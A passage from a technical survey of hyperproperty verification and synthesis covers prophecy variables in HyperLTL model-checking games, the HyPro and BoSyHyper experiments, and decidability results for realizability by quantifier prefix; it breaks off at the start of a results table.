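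Lookahead cannot make a false formula pass, because it only gives the verifier more information about π, and the formula allows π′ to depend on all of π. But it makes the game larger, since each vertex must also store the steps by which the refuter is ahead. If every state has two successors, ten steps of lookahead can multiply the number of vertices by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Winter and Zimmermann (2025), in *Prophecies all the Way*, explain that a fixed lookahead is enough exactly when a program can compute the matching run while reading the given run from left to right. No program can do this for the earlier formula in which position 1 of the matching run must show whether *a* ever occurs on π, so no fixed lookahead is enough for it.

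But knowing whether *a* will ever occur on π would be enough to win the game for that formula, and a prophecy provides this single bit of information.

### How prophecies enter the game

A prophecy is a set of possible futures of the given run, such as those in which *a* holds at the next position. At every step, the refuter tells the verifier whether the rest of π belongs to the set, since the refuter decides how π continues. Two changes ensure that its answers are truthful.

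The system gets a new proposition *p*, called a prophecy variable, which may be true or false at any step. The refuter therefore sets *p* on π in each round. The formula gets a premise saying that *p* is always correct. For the prophecy X a_π, the example becomes

∀π. ∃π′. G(p_π ↔ X a_π) → G F (a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

The verifier now chooses *a* on π′ exactly when *p* is true on π. If the refuter always sets *p* correctly, the verifier's choices are also correct. If the refuter ever sets *p* wrongly, the premise is false and the verifier wins the play.

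Although this premise comes after "exists", it is harmless because it concerns only π, which the verifier can't affect. Prophecies in a "for all, exists" game likewise must not concern π′, because the verifier could falsify them by its own moves, as Winter and Zimmermann point out.

Adding prophecies never changes whether the formula is true:

- If the original formula is true, so is the new one. Any pair of runs that satisfies the original body also satisfies the body with the extra premise.
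- If the new formula is true, take any run π of the original system and set *p* correctly at every step. The new formula provides a match for this labelled run. Since the premise is true, the pair satisfies the original body. Deleting *p* gives a match in the original system. ∎

A badly chosen prophecy therefore can't produce a false proof, though it may be useless. Each prophecy variable also enlarges the game by doubling the number of system states.

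Prophecies also matter for realistic requirements. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a program that freely picks one of two branches before the next secret bit *h* arrives. On one branch the public output *o* equals *h*, and on the other it is the opposite. GNI holds because, for any secret and any output, one of the branches gives that combination. But the verifier has to pick the branch on the third run π″ before the refuter shows the next secret on π and the next output on π′. With the prophecies X h_π and X o_π′, the verifier knows both values in advance. If they match, it picks the branch where *o* equals *h*, and otherwise it picks the other branch.

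A prediction is needed because the program makes its choice one step before the effect becomes visible. The formula itself doesn't refer to next positions, since its body only compares the runs at equal positions.

### A set of prophecies that is always enough

Coenen and colleagues left the choice of prophecies to the user. Beutner and Finkbeiner show how to compute them. They begin with formulas whose body is a safety property and use one prophecy for each automaton state q and system state s:

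"Some run that starts in s matches the rest of the given run, with the automaton starting in q."

At each step, the verifier looks up the automaton's current state and moves to any successor whose prophecy is true. If the formula is true, such a successor always exists. At the start, π has some match, and the prophecy for that match's first state is true. Later, because the last prophecy was true, some run from the current state matches the rest of π, and the next state of that run is a successor whose prophecy is true. Nothing can match from a bad state, so the automaton never enters one.

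If the example used G instead of G F, and so required a correct value at every position, this construction would produce the prophecy X a_π that was chosen by hand above. It fails with G F because infinitely many correct values can still follow a wrong one. Both states therefore remain safe at every step, so all the reachable prophecies are true and give the verifier no information.

The verifier needs to make progress as well as stay safe, so Beutner and Finkbeiner use prophecies that compare the available moves. The prophecy for a move is true if the move is safe and no other move can lead to an accepting state of the automaton sooner. Prophecies such as "a correct value is possible within n steps" would also help, but infinitely many would be needed because n has no upper limit. A verifier that always picks a move whose prophecy is true gets at least one step closer to an accepting state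 each time, so it reaches accepting states infinitely often. In the example, the fastest way to reach one is to show the next value of π correctly right now.

Extending this further to all temporal bodies gives their main theorem. For every finite system and every "for all, exists" formula of HyperLTL, there is a finite set of prophecies with which the verifier wins if and only if the formula is true. An algorithm can compute this set without first determining whether the formula is true, so if the verifier loses with the full set, the formula is false.

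Some simpler kinds of prophecy are not enough:

- *Prophecies in LTL.* Suppose position 0 of the match must show whether *b* holds at some even position of the given run. LTL can't express "at some even position". Automata can, so the theorem allows any prophecy that a finite automaton can recognize.
- *Prophecies about one run at a time.* Suppose a formula starts with "for all π, for all π′", and the first value of the match has to show whether π and π′ are equal forever. Any finite number of yes-or-no facts about single runs sorts the infinitely many runs into finitely many classes. Two different runs that start with the same value then fall into the same class, and the verifier can't tell a pair of equal runs from a pair of these two. The joint prophecy G(a_π ↔ a_π′) gives the answer directly.

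For a fixed formula, roughly n log n prophecies are always enough for a system with n states, and some systems need a number that grows at least with log n. Each prophecy doubles the state space, so checking a formula with the full set can take time doubly exponential in the size of the system. The exact automata method needs only polynomial memory in that size, so in the worst case, making the game complete adds more computation than the game saves.

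### Experiments with HyPro

Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool HyPro first solves the game without prophecies. If the verifier loses, HyPro tries the computed prophecies one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. It reports a violation if the verifier still loses with all of them. A selection of results:

| Test | States | Prophecies computed | Fewest needed | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNI for a program with 4-bit variables | 129 | not used | 0 | holds | 25.3 s |
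| Symmetry for a program with 7-bit variables | 512 | not used | 0 | holds | 9.6 s |
| GNI for the program that picks a branch early | 7 | 14 | 1 | holds | 0.5 s |
| The largest system that needed a prophecy | 20 | 42 | 1 | holds | 1.2 s |
| The slowest test with prophecies | 4 | 16 | 3 | holds | 14.5 s |
| A false formula | 4 | 9 | none suffice | fails | 0.8 s |

The symmetry property requires that for every run there is one with the opposite outcome. It involves two runs, while GNI involves three, which helps explain why the GNI test took longer on a smaller system. HyPro ran these tests without preprocessing. When it merged states that behave alike before checking, it verified systems with up to 55,000 states within a few seconds, because the merged systems stayed small.

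Nine of the true formulas could not be verified without prophecies. Seven needed one prophecy and two needed three, out of 6 to 42 that HyPro computed. The program that picks a branch early needed only one, although the manual solution uses two, because a single joint prophecy can indicate whether the next secret and the next output agree, and the verifier needs no other information about the future.

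These numbers suggest that the verifier often needs very little information about the future, but the evidence is limited. The nine systems have only 2 to 20 states, and Beutner and Finkbeiner collected them to show the need for prophecies. The implementation also guarantees completeness only for safety bodies, though it succeeded on some others. No earlier tool could verify any of the nine or, in general, prove that a "for all, exists" formula is false. The researchers nevertheless expected a tool based on complementation to easily outperform their explicit construction. AutoHyper, a complete tool of this kind, appeared the following year.

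### Why the same game fails for other prefixes

Some requirements have a longer or different prefix. For example, an overseer may want to verify that on some run, an auditor knows that the agent doesn't know whether an audit is coming. This requires a run such that, for every run that looks the same to the auditor, there are two runs that look the same as that one to the agent, one with an audit ahead and one without. The prefix is "exists, for all, exists, exists".

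The obvious approach is to let the verifier move all the "exists" copies and the refuter all the "for all" copies, as before. Beutner and Finkbeiner showed in 2025 that this can prove false formulas. In a system that can choose *a* or not-*a* freely at each step after the start, consider

∃π₁. ∀π₂. (X X X a_π₁) ↔ (X X a_π₂)

The formula requires a single run π₁ whose value of *a* at position 3 matches the value at position 2 of every run π₂. It is false because *a* holds at position 2 in some of the system's runs and not in others, so no single run can match them all. But in the game, the refuter must choose position 2 of π₂ before the verifier chooses position 3 of π₁, so the verifier can copy the value and win.

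In this example, the verifier has too much information, rather than too little as in the earlier one. It can adapt π₁ to π₂ in the game, but the formula requires the same π₁ for every π₂.

### One player for each run

The remedy is to give each run its own player and limit what that player sees. For a formula with runs π₁ to πₙ, a vertex ⟨s₁, …, sₙ, q, p⟩ contains the states of all n copies, the automaton's state q and the player p whose turn it is. Players 1 to n move in order and then start again. Player p sees the states of copies 1 to p, that is, its own run and those quantified before it. It must make the same move after any two histories that look the same to it.

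The players of the "exists" runs form a team. They agree on their strategies in advance and win if the automaton accepts the runs, whatever the other players do. In the example, player 1 sees only its own run, which forces it to choose one value for position 3. Player 2 can make that value wrong, so the false formula no longer passes.

If the team wins, the formula holds, whatever its quantifier prefix. Each strategy depends only on runs quantified earlier, so feeding it those runs step by step produces a run that the formula allows. For "for all, exists" formulas, the new game is equivalent to the old one because the verifier already sees both runs.

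It is often undecidable who wins a game between teams with partial information. If each of two players sees something that the other doesn't, each has to consider what the other may have seen, what the other thinks about that, and so on. Here the information is hierarchical, meaning that the players can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as those before. Player 4, for example, sees everything that player 2 sees, so it can work out what player 2's strategy will do. Algorithms can use this order to handle the players one at a time, which makes it decidable whether the team wins.

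The check can still take a lot of computation. If a player can't see the whole vertex, an algorithm may have to track the set of all vertices that fit what the player has seen, and n vertices have 2ⁿ subsets. Beutner and Finkbeiner suggest searching first for strategies without memory, which takes much less computation. Any winning strategy this search finds is still a proof, but the search can miss strategies that need memory.

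### Complete for "exists, for all"

For formulas with all "exists" quantifiers in front, the game gives the exact answer even without prophecies. If such a formula is true, there are fixed "exists" runs that work against every choice of the remaining runs, so the players of the "exists" runs can follow them without observing anything. Researchers in automated planning call this task *conformant planning*, which means finding a plan that works without observations.

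This also gives a complete method for "for all, exists" formulas, because the negation of such a formula begins with "exists". The negation of the standard example is

∃π. ∀π′. F G (a_π′ ↔ ¬X a_π)

For the negation to be true, a single run π would have to make every π′ wrong from some position onwards. Player 1 has to build π without seeing π′, and the run π′ that always shows the next value of π defeats any π it builds. Player 1 therefore loses, so the negation is false and the original formula is true. The refuter won the original game only because it could see the verifier's choices.

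Winning the original game gives a strategy for finding matches, while winning the negated game gives a run that has no match, which is a counterexample to the formula. If player 1 loses the negated game, the formula is true, but the result doesn't include a simple rule for building the matching run.

With longer prefixes, the team may again need predictions. Beutner and Finkbeiner give each "exists" player its own predictions, or prophecies, about only the runs quantified before its own. The formula attaches each prophecy variable to the "for all" run just before that player's run, so players earlier in the order can't see it. For the prefix "for all, exists, for all, exists", player 2 gets a prophecy about π₁ alone, and player 4 gets one about the joint future of π₁, π₂ and π₃.

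Beutner and Finkbeiner conjecture that some finite set of prophecies is enough for any prefix. Winter and Zimmermann prove this for a closely related game, in which prophecies concern only the "for all" runs. The difficulty is that a good move for player 2 may depend on what all possible runs π₃ would do, while its prophecies must not reveal which π₃ will come. To compute suitable prophecies, Winter and Zimmermann have to complement automata, the step that the game was meant to avoid. It is an open question whether a complete method can do without complementation.

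### What to conclude from a lost game

A win always proves the formula for the model. What a loss means depends on the game:

| Prefix and game | The "exists" side loses |
|---|---|
| For all, exists, with no prophecies or some chosen by hand | The formula may be true or false |
| For all, exists, with a complete set of prophecies | The formula is false |
| Exists, for all, with partial information | The formula is false |
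| Longer prefixes, with no prophecies or some chosen by hand | The formula may be true or false |

When the verifier's loss in a "for all, exists" game is inconclusive, the refuter's winning strategy can still provide a run to check. If the refuter plays it against any simple verifier strategy, and both strategies depend only on the current vertex, the play ends in a repeating loop and gives one concrete run π. An ordinary search can then determine whether π has a match, without complementation.

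If it has none, the formula is false and π is the counterexample.

If π does have a match, the formula is still undecided, but the match shows what information the verifier lacked. In the standard example, suppose the verifier never chooses *a*. The refuter then chooses *a* at every position from 1 onwards. The run that always shows *a* is a match, and it differs from the verifier's choices at position 0, where the next value of π would be *a*, which suggests the prophecy "*a* holds next". Beutner and Finkbeiner proposed automating this kind of search but left it to future work. If no helpful prophecy is found, one can use an exact checker or the negated game.

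Before adding a prophecy, one should ask whether the requirement allows foresight. In the program that picks a branch early, the verifier wins only if it knows the next secret. The real program doesn't know it, so someone who wants the program itself to be able to hide the secret should use a strategic requirement such as stratNI, which this program fails. But the verifier's loss without prophecies doesn't prove that a program needs to foresee secrets, because the verifier in the GNI game can't see future public outputs either. For example, the earlier machine that publishes two zeros and then repeats one bit forever satisfies stratNI, but the verifier loses the GNI game without prophecies because it may have to fix the repeated bit one step before the refuter does.

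## Which specifications allow a controller to be synthesized

Synthesis starts from a formula and constructs an agent that satisfies it, whereas all the checks so far start from a finished model of the agent. The first step in synthesis is to decide whether such an agent exists, which is the realizability problem. Whether an algorithm can always decide this depends largely on the formula's quantifiers.

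### A controller as a tree

*Synthesis from hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) defines a controller as a function from finite input histories to outputs. With one input *l* and one output *o*, the function fixes *o* at position 0 before any input arrives. It then gives a value of *o* for each of the two possible first inputs, for each of the four possible sequences of two inputs, and so on. These outputs form an infinite tree that branches over the inputs, with an output at every node. Each infinite branch is a run. A formula is realizable if the branches of some such tree together satisfy it. An LTL formula restricts each branch separately, while a HyperLTL formula can also compare branches.

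Every input sequence has exactly one branch, so a controller is deterministic and input-total. Therefore, if the only inputs are the requests *l* and the audits *h*, GNI is equivalent to observational determinism, as shown earlier. A specification that includes GNI then requires a controller whose actions don't depend on audits.

A controller that uses random choices to hide a secret needs the random bits as inputs. Suppose an agent has to report audits to a colleague over a public channel, and the two share a fresh random bit *r* at every step. The agent publishes *h* XOR *r* one step later. With *r* as an input, GNI holds, as it did for the one-time pad. Without *r*, the agent would have to either reveal the audits on the public channel or leave them unreported.

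Finkbeiner and colleagues treat the dining cryptographers problem in this way. Either one of three cryptographers or the NSA has paid for their dinner. The cryptographers want to find out whether the NSA paid, but if one of them did, the other two must not learn which. Each pair shares a secret bit, and all these bits are inputs. In the well-known solution, each cryptographer announces the XOR of her two shared bits and flips the result if she paid. The secrecy requirement compares a run in which cryptographer A paid with a run in which cryptographer B paid. If the bit that A and B share differs between the runs and the other shared bits are the same, the announcements must be the same. The solution satisfies this because changing the shared bit flips the announcements of A and B, and changing who paid flips them back.

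This formula is meant to guarantee a matching run, but it needs only "for all" quantifiers, not "exists", because whoever wrote it worked out which random bits the match requires.

### Satisfiability, model checking and realizability compared

Satisfiability is a weaker condition than realizability. A formula is satisfiable if some non-empty set of runs satisfies it, even if no controller could produce that set. Suppose the agent must act exactly one step after each audit, and its actions must depend only on the requests. A set containing a single run with correctly timed actions satisfies both requirements, because that run is compared only with itself. But no controller satisfies both, because it would have to respond to audits and also act the same on two runs that differ only in their audits.

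Satisfiability checks are still useful before synthesis. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) suggests using them to find contradictory requirements early and to test whether one version of a requirement implies another. One formula implies another if and only if no non-empty set of runs satisfies the first and violates the second.

The table combines their results with those of Finkbeiner and colleagues on realizability. The model-checking column repeats the results from earlier for comparison.

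| Quantifier prefix | Satisfiability | Model checking, in the size of the system | Realizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "exists" | PSPACE-complete | logarithmic memory | PSPACE-complete |
| One "for all" (LTL) | PSPACE-complete | logarithmic memory | decidable in doubly exponential time |
| Several "for all", linear fragment | PSPACE-complete | logarithmic memory | decidable, in non-elementary time |
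| Several "for all", in general | PSPACE-complete | logarithmic memory | undecidable |
| "Exists", then one "for all" | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE | decidable |
| "Exists", then two or more "for all" | EXPSPACE-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the number of "for all" quantifiers has a fixed limit | PSPACE | undecidable |
| "For all", then "exists" | undecidable | PSPACE | undecidable |

"Non-elementary" means that no fixed-height tower of exponentials bounds the running time. In their summary, Finkbeiner and colleagues put the case with "exists" and a single "for all" in 3-EXPTIME, but in their theorem they state only that it is decidable.

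The satisfiability results in the first six rows are simple to explain. If a set of runs satisfies a formula with only "for all" quantifiers, each run in the set also satisfies it alone, so one can give all the run variables the same name and check the resulting LTL formula. For a formula with only "exists" quantifiers, a single run can represent all the witnesses if it has a separate copy of every proposition for each variable. If "for all" quantifiers follow the "exists" quantifiers, no runs besides the witnesses are needed, and the algorithm writes out every assignment of witnesses to the "for all" variables. With n witnesses and m "for all" variables, there are nᵐ assignments, which explains the higher complexity.

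Realizability is harder than satisfiability for universal formulas because a controller must have a run for every input sequence, so it can't leave out runs that would make the formula false.

### Formulas that begin with "exists"

When a formula has only "exists" quantifiers, the controller needs a few particular runs, and its other runs don't matter. But the witnesses must fit into one tree. The formula

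∃π. ∃π′. G(l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ F(o_π ↔ ¬o_π′)

is satisfiable, but if *l* is the only input, no controller satisfies it, because the same inputs would have to lead to different outputs.

Dependency formulas express what is missing. For an input *a* and an output *c*, let D(a → c) stand for

(c_π ↔ c_π′) W ((c_π ↔ c_π′) ∧ ¬(a_π ↔ a_π′))

Putting "for all π, for all π′" in front of this gives the form of observational determinism that compares outputs only up to the first difference in the inputs, so *c* depends only on the past values of *a*. The same definition works for sets of inputs and outputs.

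Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a formula with only "exists" quantifiers is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable together with the requirement that the outputs depend only on the inputs. Given suitable witnesses, the controller follows a witness as long as the inputs so far match its beginning, and sets every output to false if they match none.

If a single "for all" comes last, the remaining runs matter too. Let *t* mean that the agent has finished its job, and consider

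∃π. ∀π′. G ¬h_π ∧ ((¬t_π′) U t_π)

The agent must have a run without audits on which it finishes at least as early as on any other run. To decide whether such an agent exists, Finkbeiner and colleagues split the task between two processes. One receives no inputs and writes down a complete run π, including its inputs. The other receives all the inputs and acts as the controller. An extra LTL condition requires that if the controller's inputs always match those in π, its outputs always match those in π too.

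This condition ensures that π is a real run of the controller, because every input sequence occurs on some branch, including the one that the first process wrote down, and the condition forces the outputs to agree on that branch. The problem is then LTL synthesis for two processes, one of which has access to everything the other has, and this is decidable.

### Why two "for all" quantifiers are enough for undecidability

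The picture changes when each process has an input that the other lacks. Let one process produce *c* from *a*, and let another produce *d* from *b*. They have to satisfy an LTL formula φ together, whatever the inputs are. In HyperLTL this becomes

∀π. ∀π′. φ(π) ∧ D(a → c) ∧ D(b → d)

where φ(π) is φ with every proposition taken from π. Two controllers with separate inputs satisfy φ exactly if one controller with both inputs satisfies this formula. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm decides the two-process problem for every φ, so none decides realizability for all formulas with two "for all" quantifiers. Putting "exists" quantifiers in front doesn't help, since a formula need not use them.

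A standard argument shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the environment can ask each process separately to write out the next memory contents of a certain computer. The formula φ makes two checks:

- If both processes have had the same number of requests, their texts must be equal.
- If one process is a single request ahead, its text must follow from the other's by one step of the computation.

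Neither process can observe how many requests the other has had, so each must be ready for both checks every time. The only safe policy is to write out the real computation. If φ also requires the computation to halt, the specification is realizable if and only if the computer's program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

The problem is undecidable because of an *information fork*, in which two processes each receive something from the environment that the other doesn't. If the second process also received *a*, there would be no fork and the problem would be decidable.

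### Ordered dependencies

Many universal specifications don't contain a fork. The most useful example here is an agent that must satisfy an LTL formula φ and ignore audits:

∀π. ∀π′. φ(π) ∧ D(l → o)

This specification describes one process that receives the requests but not the audits, so its realizability is decidable for every φ. Researchers have long studied this problem as LTL synthesis with incomplete information. The formula φ may still mention audits. For example, it may require the agent to be idle one step after each audit. Since the agent can't see audits and any step could have one, it then has to be idle at every step after the first.

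The *linear fragment* generalizes this case. A universal formula belongs to it if, for controllers, it is equivalent to an LTL formula plus one dependency for each output, and the outputs can be ordered so that each may depend on every input that the previous one may depend on. The processes that produce the outputs then form a chain.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three outputs. In terms of the agent, the inputs are requests *l* and audits *h*. The outputs are the action *o*, a display *d* and a log *e*, with three requirements:

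- the action depends only on the requests, D(l → o);
- the display always shows the action, G(o ↔ d);
- the log records each audit one step later, G(h ↔ X e).

At first this looks like a fork, since the action needs only *l* and the log needs only *h*. But nothing forbids the log from using the requests as well. One can assign the inputs as follows:

| Output | Inputs it may use |
|---|---|
| *o* | *l* |
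| *d* | *l* |
| *e* | *l* and *h* |

Giving *e* access to *l* allows no new controllers, because the third requirement already determines *e* at every position after the first. The sets in the table are ordered, so the specification is in the linear fragment.

Suppose the third requirement is instead D(h → e), so that the log must not depend on requests, and an LTL formula relates the log to the action in some complicated way. The sets {l} and {h} are then not ordered, and this is the two-process problem from above. Some such LTL formulas may still allow an ordering, but in general none exists.

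An algorithm can test whether a formula is in the linear fragment. It merges all run variables into one to obtain the LTL part, then tries assigning each output a set of inputs it may depend on. With two inputs and three outputs there are 4³ = 64 assignments, but only those whose input sets can be ordered by inclusion matter. For each of these, the algorithm checks whether the LTL part and the dependencies together are equivalent to the original formula plus the requirement that all outputs depend only on the inputs. Both sides have only "for all" quantifiers, so the equivalence is decidable. The number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of inputs and outputs, and the later synthesis can take non-elementary time.

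GNI also belongs here if the controller has no random inputs, because it is then equivalent to D(l → o). If the controller has a random input, GNI keeps its "exists" quantifier and belongs in the hardest row of the table.

### Why "for all, exists" is undecidable

For this row, Finkbeiner and colleagues use the Post correspondence problem, the tile puzzle from the proof about asynchronous HyperLTL. They construct a formula with one "for all" and one "exists" that is realizable exactly if a given puzzle has a solution. For example, the puzzle with tiles a/ab and bc/c has a solution because the tiles spell "abc" along both the top and the bottom.

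The controller has a single input *i* and at each step outputs two symbols, one for the upper row and one for the lower. A dash marks the end of a row. The formula considers only runs on which *i* is false for some number of steps and then true forever, and it ignores everything before *i* becomes true:

| Input *i* | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | a / a | b / b | c / c | – / – |
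| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | ignored | b / c | c / – | – / – |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, … | ignored | ignored | – / – | – / – |

The top run must contain a solution, so its two rows must be equal, non-empty and finite. The controller could make the rows equal by writing any word twice, so the formula also requires the text to consist of tiles. For every run the formula applies to, there must be a run that has one more 0 at the start and shows the same text without its first tile. In the example, removing a/ab from the top run leaves "bc" above and "c" below, and then removing bc/c leaves both rows empty. Extra marks, which the table omits, show where each tile begins in each row.

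Removing a tile shifts the two rows by different amounts, but each tile has a fixed length, so a fixed number of X operators can describe the shift. If the puzzle has a solution, a controller can print it in this way. Conversely, if a controller satisfies the formula, its top run contains a solution, and the runs below it confirm the tiles one by one. Since no algorithm solves all tile puzzles, no algorithm can decide realizability for all such formulas.

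Finkbeiner and Hahn had already used this construction for satisfiability, which needs no inputs. Their example has the tiles a/baa, ab/aa and bba/bb. The solution uses the third, second, third and first tiles to spell "bbaabbbaa", and confirming it takes five runs. Model checking the same formulas is decidable because the system is given, so the checker only has to test that system's runs, not construct a set of runs that encodes a solution.

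According to Finkbeiner, satisfiability for full HyperLTL is complete for the class Σ¹₁, so it is as hard as deciding whether there is a set of natural numbers with a given arithmetical property. Even with unlimited time, therefore, no algorithm can confirm that a formula is satisfiable whenever it is, or that it is unsatisfiable whenever it isn't.

### Restricting the temporal operators

The tile proof depends on comparing one position of a run with a later position of another. Without such comparisons, satisfiability becomes decidable for some "for all, exists" formulas. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) reports a result by Mascle and Zimmermann on formulas with one "for all" followed by "exists" quantifiers. If the body uses F and G without nesting them, and doesn't use X, satisfiability is decidable and every satisfiable formula has a finite set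 of runs that satisfies it.

The 2022 paper adds a class that does allow X. If the body is a single F applied to a formula whose only temporal operator is X, satisfiability is decidable, even together with an arbitrary LTL specification. Replacing F with G makes the problem undecidable again when several "for all" quantifiers come first. But if the body is a safety property, a search can at least confirm that a formula is unsatisfiable whenever that is the case.

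These results can expose contradictory requirements, but they don't decide whether a controller exists. For universal formulas, satisfiability is no harder than for LTL, but realizability is undecidable. Finkbeiner's overview lists the same two prefixes with decidable realizability as the earlier work: "exists" alone, and "exists" followed by one "for all".

### Quantifying over sequences with HyperQPTL

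HyperLTL can't state that all runs share a common deadline. HyperQPTL can, because it adds quantifiers over sequences of truth values that are the same for all runs. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties*, write a common deadline for an event *e* as

∃b. ∀π. F b ∧ ((¬b) U e_π)

The deadline is the first moment when the sequence *b* is true, and *e* must happen on every run by then. HyperQPTL can also express what an observer knows at a given moment.

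Finkbeiner and colleagues find that realizability is decidable in these cases:

- The formula has no "for all" over runs.
- It has exactly one "for all" over runs. Before it come first "exists" quantifiers of either kind and then "for all" quantifiers over sequences. Any quantifiers over sequences may follow.
- It begins with several "for all" quantifiers over runs that satisfy the ordering condition of the linear fragment. Any quantifiers over sequences may follow.

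The deadline formula belongs to the second case. Outside these cases, realizability is undecidable in general. Even in the decidable cases, realizability has no elementary time bound, because satisfiability for LTL with quantifiers over sequences already requires non-elementary time.

The added quantifiers change what is decidable for realizability, but not for satisfiability or model checking. Realizability is undecidable for the prefix "for all q, exists p, for all π", although this prefix has only one quantifier over runs. In the proof, one group of sequences represents a given run and another represents its match, while the quantifier over π ensures that both are real branches of the controller's tree. The tile construction then works as before. Sequences can represent runs because every sequence of truth values occurs as an input on some branch.

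For a controller, the deadline formula is equivalent to "on every run, *e* eventually happens". If *e* could happen arbitrarily late, the tree would contain arbitrarily long beginnings without *e*. Since each node has only finitely many successors, the tree would also contain an infinite branch on which *e* never happens. A common deadline adds a further requirement when a condition can come true arbitrarily late, as in "if a request ever arrives, the agent has answered it by the deadline".

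Finkbeiner and colleagues tested their approach by searching for arbiters of limited size, which are controllers that grant clients access to a shared resource. One client had to receive each grant within a bound common to all runs. The tool found arbiters for two and three clients in at most 9.5 seconds but timed out with four. By the same argument about infinite branches, any controller that eventually answers every request from that client already meets this requirement, so the tests are better evidence of the tool's speed than of the added expressive power.

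Synthesis can be undecidable even for specifications with a single "for all" quantifier if the logic also handles data. *Smart Contract Synthesis Modulo Hyperproperties* (2022) uses HyperTSL, which extends a temporal logic for programs that store and update data. Realizability is undecidable even for that temporal logic, so the paper approximates universal HyperTSL formulas with HyperLTL formulas. A controller for the approximation can be translated into one for the original formula, but the original may have a controller even when the approximation has none.

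### What undecidability rules out

No single algorithm stops with the right answer for every formula in an undecidable class, but particular formulas in the class can still be easy. GNI on its own has a "for all, for all, exists" prefix, and a controller that never acts satisfies it. The dining cryptographers' formula has two "for all" quantifiers, and its solution can be stated in one sentence.

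Since model checking is decidable, one could also list all finite controllers in order of size and check each one. This search succeeds whenever a finite controller satisfies the formula. Otherwise it runs forever, and one can never tell from the failed checks whether a larger controller would work. A formula can also be realizable even if no finite controller satisfies it. In the two-process argument, for example, if φ requires a computation that uses more and more memory, the processes need unlimited memory to write it out.

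The problem becomes decidable when the number of candidate controllers is finite, for example because the number of states is limited. *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties* (2020) proves that synthesis is decidable for all of HyperLTL when the controller only restricts the behaviour of a given finite plant.

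## Synthesizing or repairing a controller within bounds

Because realizability is undecidable for many useful formulas, synthesis tools restrict the search. Some look only for controllers up to a given size. Others start from a finite plant and only remove some of its transitions.

### Bounded synthesis

In bounded synthesis, a solver looks for a controller with b states. If it finds none, the tool increases b and tries again. Testing the candidates one by one soon becomes impractical. With three Boolean inputs and two Boolean outputs, each state needs one of four output combinations and a successor for each of the eight input combinations. That gives about a million controllers with two states and 18 trillion with three.

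Finkbeiner and colleagues instead use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values and functions that satisfy a list of logical constraints. For a formula with n "for all" quantifiers, the constraints come from four steps:

1. Treat the controller's transition function and output function as unknowns over b states.
2. Translate the formula's body into an automaton that reads n runs in parallel and has some rejecting states. The runs violate the body exactly if the automaton can visit rejecting states infinitely often.
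3. Combine n copies of the unknown controller with this automaton, as in self-composition.
4. Require a number for every reachable combination of states. The number must never decrease from one combination to the next, and it must increase on every step into a rejecting state.

The numbers rule out violations, because a loop through a rejecting state would require a number greater than itself. If there is no such loop, suitable numbers exist, because each combination can be assigned the maximum number of rejecting states visited on any path to it. The constraints therefore have a solution exactly if some controller with b states satisfies the formula, and the solution contains that controller.

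### A decision that must stay secret

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that keeps decisions secret until publication. Its inputs are *decision*, which signals that someone has made a decision; *value*, which contains the decision; and *publish*. The hidden output *internal* stores the latest decision, and the public output *result* shows it after a publish signal.

From these functional requirements alone, the LTL synthesis tool BoSy produced a machine that changes *result* whenever there is a decision. This is an easy solution, because a machine that always keeps *result* equal to *internal* needs only two states. To prevent the leak, Finkbeiner and colleagues add a hyperproperty:

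∀π. ∀π′. (result_π ↔ result_π′) W ((result_π ↔ result_π′) ∧ (publish_π ∨ publish_π′))

On any two runs, the results must agree up to and including the first position at which either run has a publish signal. The next table compares two runs whose only difference is the value of a decision at position 0. On run A the value is 0, so *internal* and *result* stay at 0 throughout. On run B the value is 1:

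| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *publish* on both runs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *internal* on run B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *result* on run B, leaking machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *result* on run B, secure machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leaking machine violates the formula at position 1. A secure machine needs at least three states. Before publication, *result* must be the same on all runs while *internal* can be 0 or 1, which requires two states. The machine needs a third because a published 0 and a published 1 must look different.

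The formula protects only decisions made before the first publication. After that, it allows a machine to reveal each new decision immediately. An ordinary LTL condition that lets *result* change only right after a publish signal prevents this. As Finkbeiner and colleagues point out, synthesis guarantees only what the specification states, and there is no programmer who might notice what it leaves out.

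### Showing that no controller exists

Even if no controller with ten states works, one with eleven might. To prove that a universal formula is unrealizable, Finkbeiner and colleagues look for inputs on which every controller fails.

A few fixed input sequences are sometimes enough to show that no controller can satisfy a specification. For example, the earlier specification requires an agent to act exactly one step after each audit but base its actions only on the requests. It is refuted by two sequences with the same requests, one with an audit at every step and the other with none.

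Fixed sequences are not enough for "eventually the output equals the input":

∀π. F(i_π ↔ o_π)

Suppose the controller must choose each output before it sees the input at that position. Then no controller satisfies the formula, because the environment can prevent a match forever by always supplying the opposite of the current output. Yet for any finite set of input sequences, some controller succeeds on all of them. It waits until the inputs so far fit only one sequence in the set, then outputs that sequence's next value. For the sequences 000…, 111… and 0101…, two inputs are enough to identify the sequence.

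A counterexample therefore has to be a strategy that reacts to the outputs. A *k-counterexample strategy* produces k input sequences at once while observing the k output sequences. It wins if some of the resulting runs together violate the body of the formula, or if two runs differ in their outputs before they differ in their inputs, since no single controller could produce both. For any fixed k, looking for such a strategy is an ordinary LTL synthesis problem with the roles of controller and environment exchanged. If a strategy exists for some k, the formula is unrealizable.

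A tool can alternate between the two searches, increasing b in one and k in the other. Realizability is undecidable for universal formulas, so for some of them neither search ever succeeds.

### Experiments with BoSyHyper

The prototype BoSyHyper implements both searches, for universal formulas only. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested it with two kinds of controller. In a Moore machine the output depends only on the current state, while in a Mealy machine it can also depend on the current input. A selection of results, where a dash means that they report none:

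| Specification | Verdict | Moore machine | Mealy machine |
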